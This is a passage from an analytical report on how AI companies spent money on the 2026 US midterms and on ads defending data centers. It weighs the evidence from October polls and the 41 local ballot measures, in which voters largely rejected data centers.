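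| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) group | Three super PACs for candidates who favor AI regulation | $40 million from Anthropic, the rest mostly from unknown donors |

According to Sledge's analysis of FEC records, the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million, or 42%, went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a supporter of AI safety rules who ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future's network opposed him and Public First's supported him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who was already the favorite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, according to Fortune (2026).

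Only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public hates the data center boom. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), so a lack of money does not explain the small share, at least for that group.

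Claypool's explanation is plausible but hard to distinguish from ordinary strategy. A super PAC can gain allies in Congress cheaply by supporting candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes both AI and cryptocurrency groups as undefeated in races they were always going to win. The cryptocurrency groups had no data centers to defend. One observer told Fortune that such spending is partly meant to send a signal to other politicians. Spending heavily in a single primary can do that better than spending small sums in dozens of contested races.

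The ads seldom argued for AI. Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns for or against candidates and found that the ads often did not mention AI. Think Big promoted Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, as someone who had "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission praised Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both groups. Public First's super PACs also ran ads that were friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience.

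Adding the networks' election spending to the industry's data center campaign is therefore misleading. An ad about MAGA cannot change anyone's opinion of a data center, though it can help elect a legislator who may later vote on AI rules, which the two networks disagreed about. Some smaller groups did enter races where data centers were a major issue. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reported in late October that one group, Tomorrow Together, was putting $2.5 million into ads against Jon Husted in Ohio and Roger Marshall in Kansas.

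### Restrictions by states and towns

The industry had reason to worry about government restrictions. More than 530 counties and municipalities had restricted or banned data centers by August, according to Heatmap Pro. That is a little over 1% of the roughly 39,000 general-purpose local governments in the US, but most of the others have never received a proposal. In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul announced a statewide moratorium while the state wrote standards, International Business Times reports. Other governors halted sales tax exemptions for new projects, and some states tried to make data centers pay for their own power supply, use less water and disclose more, according to PBS.

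Oregon Connects registered as a nonprofit on March 4, the day the Oregon House voted for a one-year pause on a property tax break that data centers use. The debate over the bill could have prompted the group's formation, but the vote itself can't have, since someone had to prepare the paperwork beforehand. In North Carolina, more than two dozen counties and cities had passed moratoriums and the legislature was considering two bills when the ads ran.

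But restrictions do not explain why the America Connects campaign began. In June 2024 most people had heard little about data centers, and even nine months later more voters supported than opposed one in their area. The campaign started in Virginia, where the industry was largest. Levi told Heatmap that partners and the public had asked the industry to communicate better, and that "silence breeds mistrust". His explanation fits the campaign's early start better than a response to bans does, though the spread to other states fits both.

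Critics question how open the campaign was. Dirk Knudsen, who edits a community newspaper in Hillsboro, called it an "out-of-state public affairs blitz" designed to win consent before Oregonians could consider the effects on power, water and taxes. Levi told Baumhardt that the campaign's purpose was transparency. The ads explained the industry's position, but they ran under the names of local-sounding groups whose spokespeople would not say who had paid for them.

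Build American AI announced its campaign weeks after New York's moratorium and soon after Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid approvals in Texas. Abbott's separate pause on data center permits came in late September, too late to have prompted the campaign. The group chose to start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin rather than New York or Texas. In Kansas, a possible moratorium had come up in both parties' primaries for governor, and Ohio had 21 of the 41 local ballot measures. Moore notes that OpenAI was planning a massive data center in central Ohio and a $15 billion one in Port Washington, Wisconsin. OpenAI's president was one of Leading the Future's main donors, so the company's projects may have influenced the choice of states, though no public document confirms this.

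The $50 million campaign cost about 2.5% as much as the average large data center project, which costs more than $2 billion. This comparison doesn't show how much profit a project would make, but a company that expects to earn a return for decades could reasonably spend that much to keep a few projects from being blocked.

The group's choice of model states suggests that it feared bans more than regulation. It named Texas, Colorado and Georgia, even though Abbott had just halted grid approvals in Texas. It praised his demand that companies pay for what they consume. Georgia is a stranger choice for a group with that message, because its tax exemptions for data centers cost the state an estimated $2.5 billion in a single year.

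### The 2027 legislative sessions

Build American AI said it would expand its campaign as state legislatures developed bills for their 2027 sessions, which suggests that the midterms were not its only concern. But the group also had a legal reason to describe its work as being about policy, because a 501(c)(4) group may not make electing candidates its main activity.

The rest of the industry's actions are better evidence. On September 28 the American Infrastructure Alliance (2026) announced itself as the first nationwide coalition of labor and business for data center construction. OpenAI, Blackstone and SoftBank formed it, and its first job was to stop states from blocking AI data centers, according to *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (Cawley, 2026). The coalition gave the industry union allies who could speak credibly about construction jobs.

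Another national nonprofit, Data Centers Work, launched on November 9, six days after the election and too late to help any midterm candidate. Everett (2026), in *Data Centers Work*, reports that the group presented Alabama's data center law and a Meta campus in Montgomery as its models. Because it was a different organization from Build American AI, its timing is not direct evidence about the August campaign, but it shows that parts of the industry still saw a need for persuasion after the election.

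The industry also spent money on state politics earlier in the year. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a super PAC backed by Meta, which owns data center campuses in Texas, spent more than $1.2 million on the state's primaries, including races for comptroller and the legislature. Tiffany Muller of End Citizens United, a group that wants to limit money in politics, told the newspaper that AI-aligned super PACs were "expecting a return on that investment".

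Build American AI's older goal, national AI rules, also made state governments its main opponents. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for a ten-year federal ban on state regulation of AI, which failed in the Senate. But a law that stops states from regulating AI models would not necessarily stop a county from refusing a building permit. To protect construction, the industry had to persuade states and towns, which may be why Build American AI, founded to lobby for federal rules, began advertising in Kansas.

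### Whether the industry was protecting candidates

The timing suggests that the August campaign may have been a response to the National Republican Senatorial Committee. The committee's memo, which asked AI companies to defend data centers because the issue was hurting Husted, became public on August 19. Twelve days later, Build American AI announced its campaign, which included Ohio among its first three states, and a new super PAC for candidates.

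The memo probably did not start the campaign, though it may have sped up the announcement or affected the choice of Ohio. Twelve days is a short time to plan a campaign in three states, and when Axios published the memo, it reported that technology companies were already scrambling to prepare media campaigns before opinion hardened. AI executives and top Republicans had told Axios that their internal polls showed data centers to be about as popular as spent nuclear waste.

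The choice of Wisconsin is hard to explain as an attempt to help an ally, because both candidates for governor there were attacking data centers and accusing each other of being too friendly to the industry. In Kansas, too, ads for the Republican Ty Masterson linked data centers to rising energy costs, according to NPR. Among the best-known races in the three states, only Ohio's Senate race had a Republican who clearly stood to gain from ads in favor of data centers.

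Republican strategists seemed to think the industry wasn't helping them enough. One operative complained to Axios that the companies' communications teams "don't know how to fight" and were used to "fluffy ads". If the industry had mainly wanted to protect Husted, the obvious method would have been to run ads that directly answered Brown's.

The new super PAC still shows that the plan included supporting candidates. Trying to change opinion on an issue makes it less risky for an organization to reward politicians who take its side. If voters became more comfortable with data centers, allied politicians of both parties would benefit, including Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, whose approach Build American AI had praised. The evidence, which is clearest in Ohio, supports the view that helping these politicians was a secondary aim.

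### The bet on data centers that pay their own costs

Curi concluded that advocates were counting on voters to accept construction when companies cover their own costs, bring in local tax revenue and give communities a choice. Advocates had some reason for this, since support rose sharply in some polls when the question included a benefit or a safeguard. Republicans, Democrats and companies could also share this position without agreeing about AI.

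The industry was already promising that data centers would pay their costs before Republicans recommended this message in their August memo. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon had all signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, and the America Connects ads included the promise by July. The belief helps explain what the ads said, but it does not fully explain why companies needed to advertise, since they could also have made the point by paying more and letting people see the results.

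According to Levi, the companies were already committed to paying for their energy, and the public needed to hear about it. Critics think the public already understood the situation. Jenni Denekas of the environmental group 1000 Friends of Oregon said that if Oregonians were getting such a great deal, fewer would be worried about the costs. On July 27, while the Oregon campaign was running, the Hillsboro City Council voted unanimously for a 120-day moratorium on approving new data centers.

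Part of this dispute is about what counts as a cost. A company can honestly claim to pay for its electricity even if critics object to its tax breaks. An ad that promises to cover "their costs" leaves unclear whether those include the tax breaks, and a viewer worried about a rising power bill may take it as a guarantee that the bill will not rise, which no company can give.

Mary Maclean Asbill of the Southern Environmental Law Center told NC Newsline that she wished the companies would spend the money on communities' concerns instead of on ads. Amazon announced such spending on October 2, promising $1 billion for communities with data centers. It had already spent more than $1 billion in such places over the previous three years, according to AP's *Amazon to invest $1B into data center communities amid backlash against rollouts* (2026), so the new promise is an increase only if the company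 spends the money faster.

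## The October polls and the November votes

The first polls conducted well after the AI industry began its August campaign appeared in October. They found about as much opposition to data centers as the summer polls had, or slightly more. On November 3, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. These results make a large national shift in the industry's favor very unlikely. The industry's ads may still have had an effect, because nobody knows how opinion would have developed without them.

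### What people told pollsters in October

ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults on Ipsos's probability panel from October 9 to 13, more than five weeks after Build American AI announced its campaign. ABC News reports that 66% opposed building new data centers in the United States and 30% supported it. Asked about a new data center in their own community, 72% were opposed. The margin of error is 2 points for questions asked of the full sample and 2.8 points for those asked of half of it, according to ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026).

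The six-point gap between the national and local questions is half the gap Change Research found in April. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different firms. But a narrower gap would make sense if more people had come to object to data centers anywhere, not only to one nearby.

Majorities of Democrats (81%), independents (76%) and Republicans (58%) opposed a data center in their community. Opposition was somewhat higher in rural areas (78%) than in suburbs (72%) and cities (69%). It was also higher among adults under 30 (80%) than among those 65 and older (69%), which supports Annenberg's finding about age over Navigator's. That 11-point gap would exceed its margin of error, about 8 points, even if only about 200 of the younger group and 270 of the older group answered the question.

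Another October poll found less opposition but little support. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that 63% of voters did not want an AI data center nearby and 13% supported one. Among Democrats, 80% were opposed and 4% in favor. Among Trump's most committed supporters, 40% opposed a data center within 10 miles of their home and 29% were in favor. The 24% of all voters who took neither side probably explain most of the difference from the ABC poll, since 83% of those who took a side were opposed.

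Cawley (2026), in *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US*, reported on October 5 that nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed new facilities. In late August, YouGov had found the same rounded share opposed to a data center in their community. These results do not show that opinion stayed the same, because people can answer differently about new facilities in general than about a local one.

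In Ohio, one of the first three states in Build American AI's campaign, 71% of residents favored a temporary ban on new data center construction in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, Trapnell reports. Earlier polls in the state found 55% opposed to data centers near them in April and, later, 65% of voters opposed to data centers built for AI, according to Pluribus News. Each figure came from a different question, so the increase doesn't establish that opposition grew. For example, someone who wants data centers with stricter rules could reasonably favor a pause while the state writes them.

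### How the results compare with earlier polls

Polls can show whether opinion changed after August only if their questions were similar before and after. The table lists the best available pairs. A dash means the pollster's report does not give the figure.

| Question | Before the August campaign: support / oppose | After it began: support / oppose | Change in opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local data center, about a quarter on neither side | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July: 14% / 61% | Political Wire, on the CNBC report, October: 13% / 63% | +2 points |
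| Local data center, few or none on neither side | Gallup, March: 27% / 71% | ABC News, October: – / 72% | +1 point |
| Local data center, likely voters | Rasmussen Reports, June: 39% / 52% | Rasmussen Reports, November: – / 57% | +5 points |
| New data centers across the country | Change Research, April: 36% / 53% | ABC News, October: 30% / 66% | +13 points |

The first pair is the closest match in time and in the share of people who took no side. It suggests that opinion barely moved between early July and October, although the figures come from different pollsters.

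The second pair is less convincing as a measure of change. Opposition rose quickly in every repeated poll during the spring and summer, so a comparison that starts in March should show a rise of more than one point. Gallup interviewed people by telephone, while Ipsos used an online questionnaire. Some people answer differently when talking to an interviewer, so the small change probably reflects the difference in methods more than it reflects opinion.

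Part of the 13-point increase in the last pair comes from differences in the answer choices. About 11% of Change Research's respondents took no side, compared with 4% in the ABC poll. Among those who took a side, opposition rose from 60% to 69%, and much of that rise could have come before the industry's campaign.

Only the Rasmussen pair comes from a single firm. Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) gives the June wording, which described the subject as "massive data centers needed to meet the demand driven by artificial intelligence systems". If the November question was the same, the true change was probably an increase of 1 to 9 points. But the increase could have happened in July or August, and Rasmussen published the second poll nearly three weeks after the election, when people had also seen news of the ballot results.

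None of the four pairs shows a fall in opposition. Taken together, they suggest that it stayed level or rose slightly after the summer.

### What the 41 ballot measures would do

Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states. In 13 places on the list, the ballot question asked voters to allow or endorse data centers, so a "no" vote opposed them. CNBC's description of all 41 measures as restrictions on construction is therefore not quite right. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) sorts the measures for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US elections.

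| Measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Partial ban, often only on large data centers | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Zoning rules for areas without any | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Approved |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Approved |
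| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Approved |
| Advisory statement against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Advisory statement in favor | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Rejected |
| Rezoning of residential land | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio | Rejected |
| Permission for a site, or terms for talks with a developer | 2 | Boulder City, Nevada; Ashville, Ohio | Rejected |
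| Extra review of industrial projects | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Rejected |

The 27 approvals are better evidence of opposition than the 13 rejections of questions that favored data centers, because voters who do not understand a ballot question or have no opinion on it often vote "no" to keep things as they are. That habit would have helped opponents in Wilmington and hurt them in the towns that proposed a ban.

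The measures also differ greatly in what they can stop. The nine advisory measures have no legal force. Grove City now requires a public vote on any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts or need over half a million gallons of water a day. The power limit is the strictest of the three for a typical project, since the average large data center in development would draw 62 megawatts. In Janesville, a proposed data center on a former car factory site needs voters' approval if it would cost more than $450 million. Perry's measure requires developers of hyperscale data centers to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives, but it does not block construction.

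Trapnell lists five Ohio towns that approved outright bans (Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua), while Bonatesta counts only three full bans in the state. The other two probably contain narrow exceptions, and Ballotpedia classifies a ban with such exceptions as partial.

Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters raised concerns about energy bills, land use and local control. A town can use these measures to protect its land and keep control of a site, but it can do much less about bills if companies build elsewhere on the same regional grid.

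Another count, by Redbud Consulting, lists 45 measures, again with only one win for the industry, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*. Redbud's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) drew on Ballotpedia's list and added information from county election offices and local news. The two counts therefore overlap heavily and do not independently confirm each other.

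### The size of the votes and the exception in Harwood

In Boulder City, nearly 71% of voters rejected allowing data centers on city-owned land in the Eldorado Valley, according to *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?* (Heath, 2026). Registered Republicans outnumber Democrats in the city by more than two to one. In Conneaut, Ohio, about two-thirds of voters supported the town's restrictions.

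Voters had already rejected data centers by similar or larger margins before the industry's August campaign. They favored limits in all six local votes held earlier in the year. Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved restrictions by roughly two to one in April (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). In Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, 86% of the votes in an early June count favored a permanent ban (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*). The towns and ballot questions differed, so the lower shares in Boulder City and Conneaut do not mean that opposition had weakened by November.

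Harwood, a town of about 940 people near Fargo, was the exception. There, 325 of 430 voters (76%) rejected a town charter amendment that would have required independent reviews and public hearings for industrial projects. The developer Applied Digital had started building a 160-acre data center in the town in September 2025, about three weeks after residents learned of the project. Rogelberg reports that the data center was due to be fully operational in 2027, with Oracle as its user, and could expand to 900 acres.

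The Harwood vote was a win for the industry, but it is weak evidence that residents wanted more data centers. They were not voting on whether to have the first one, and the reviews would also have applied to other industrial projects. Michael Swartz, the software developer who led the campaign for the measure, said local authorities had hampered it. The vote count alone cannot show whether that or national advertising affected the result.

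Places with ballot measures are not typical of the country. Measures usually reach the ballot where people are already fighting over a project. Ohio had 125 local moratoriums before its 21 measures came to a vote (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). The 41 measures covered fewer than 41 places, since four were in Wilmington. National polls are a better guide to how many Americans oppose data centers, but the ballot results show something polls cannot: people in these places acted on their opposition when their vote had consequences.

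Ohio, Kansas and Wisconsin, where Build American AI started its ad campaign, had 25 of the 41 measures. The data center industry lost all 25, and its only win was in another state. These losses do not show that the ads backfired, because the group may have chosen those states for their already strong opposition, and statewide ads may not have reached many people in the towns that voted.

### Why a candidate's win cannot be credited to data centers

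Sherrod Brown, who had made data centers a central issue, defeated Jon Husted in Ohio's Senate race, as Republican strategists had feared. Rasmussen Reports wrote that opposition to data centers had "a huge impact" on the midterms.

Democrats were doing well almost everywhere, however. By the afternoon of November 5 they had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, Bonatesta reports, and Republicans had not increased their numbers in any chamber. In October's ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, Democrats led the House vote 52% to 44% among likely voters, and their lead among registered voters had grown to 8 points from 3 in July. Brown was also a well-known former senator who already led by eight points in an August poll, so a Democrat in his position could have won without mentioning data centers.

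In exit polls, data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities opposed having one in their community, nationally and in every Senate battleground. Most opponents voted for Democrats, and CBS concluded that the opposition had benefited the party.

That conclusion goes further than the numbers do. Democrats were more likely to oppose data centers in the first place, so most opponents would have voted Democratic even if the issue had changed nobody's vote. Suppose that an electorate has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and that all of them vote for their own party. With the October poll's rates of local opposition, the Democratic share of opponents would be

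81 / (81 + 58) ≈ 58%.

To show that opposition to data centers affected votes, an exit poll would have to find that opponents voted Democratic more often than their party, past votes and other opinions would predict. The CBS results suggest otherwise for Republicans, most of whom opposed a local data center but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Voters who decided months earlier can also call data centers a major factor even if the issue didn't change their vote.

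Results in areas with data center disputes suggest that the issue had a limited effect on candidate races. A Heatmap analysis cited by Heath found that communities fighting data centers largely voted as they had before. Boulder City voters decisively rejected data centers but also comfortably re-elected a mayor who had been open to one. Nevada candidates who promised to rein in data centers mostly won, but politicians of both parties there had tried to distance themselves from the industry, so the promise did not distinguish winners from losers very well.

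The races for governor are even less useful as a test, because voters who opposed data centers had no clear choice in Wisconsin or Kansas. In Wisconsin, David Crowley and Tom Tiffany each accused the other of being too close to the industry. In Kansas, Ty Masterson had faced attacks over tax incentives for data centers, but his stance was similar to the Democrat Ethan Corson's, according to the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*.

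Georgia's clearest result came in June, when Burt Jones lost the Republican runoff. The ads against him were mainly about corruption, and the vote was more than two months before Build American AI's campaign, so it cannot show whether that campaign helped or hurt anyone.

The issue may have mattered more in very local contests. The Washington Examiner describes a Republican primary for a county office around Festus, Missouri, where residents were fighting a $6 billion project. The winner had criticized how officials communicated about it, while several rivals had taken no public position. Local groups had driven people to the polls. No Democrat was running, so neither party loyalty nor a national swing can explain the result, though other differences between the candidates could.

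### Whether the industry's ads changed opinion

A simple projection seems to favor the industry. Opposition in Annenberg's polls rose 12 points in four months, from 49% to 61%, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026). If it had kept rising at that rate, it would have reached about

61% + (3 × 3) = 70%

by early October. The poll in CNBC's report found 63%. Someone at Build American AI could argue that the campaign had prevented seven points of further opposition.

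Opposition was already growing more slowly before the campaign. In Heatmap's polls it rose 19 points between February and May, but only about five between May and August. Adding five points to Annenberg's summer figure gives 66%, which is only three points above the October result, and two pollsters can easily differ by that much. Growth also has to slow eventually because fewer people remain to be persuaded. The projection is therefore not good evidence that the ads worked, although it does show why flat polls cannot prove that they failed.

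Other things changed besides the industry's ads. Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on data center ads in the general election, nearly all of them critical, and these may have offset the effect of the industry's ads. President Trump's attack on towns that refuse data centers and Amazon's $1 billion promise could also have moved opinion. A national poll measures the combined effect of all this. The earlier polls are not a baseline free of industry advertising, because America Connects was already running commercials in several states by July.

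A small effect from the ads would be hard to detect in these polls. If the ads had lowered national opposition by two points, the ABC poll would have found roughly 72% instead of 74%, a difference no larger than its margin of error, though the same change could matter in a close council vote. The polls do show, with reasonable confidence, that the first two months of the campaign did not make local data centers popular with the public as a whole.

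### What a proper test would need

Researchers could measure the effect if the industry agreed to show its ads in some places and not in others. The US has about 210 television markets. Researchers would pair markets with similar politics, electricity prices and planned data centers, then flip a coin to decide which one in each pair got the ads. Because the choice was random, candidates' ads and national news would, on average, affect both groups equally. Researchers could then attribute a difference in opinion to the industry's ads.

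Comparing Ohio with Indiana, for example, would not serve the same purpose, because Build American AI selected Ohio for its own reasons, and Ohio also had a Senate race about data centers and more than half of the ballot measures.

The test would also need large samples. Assume that 65% of people oppose a local data center and that weighting produces the same design effect as in Annenberg's polls, about 1.7. To bring the margin of error for the difference between the two groups down to three points, the number of interviews in each group would have to be

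1.7 × 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 / (0.03 / 1.96)² ≈ 3,300.

Even with 6,600 interviews in total, a true effect of exactly three points would be distinguishable from chance only about half the time. People in one market also share local news, so adding markets would help more than adding interviews in the same markets. Interviewing the same people before and after the ads would reduce the number of interviews needed and show whether opponents had become supporters or only less sure.

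The pollsters should not mention the ads or the industry's promises before asking for an opinion, and they should ask again a month or two later to see whether any change lasted. A platform could withhold online ads from a random share of users, which would be cheaper than dividing up television markets. Build American AI planned to expand its campaign as states prepared for their 2027 legislative sessions, and it could still run such a test by randomly choosing which markets get the ads first.
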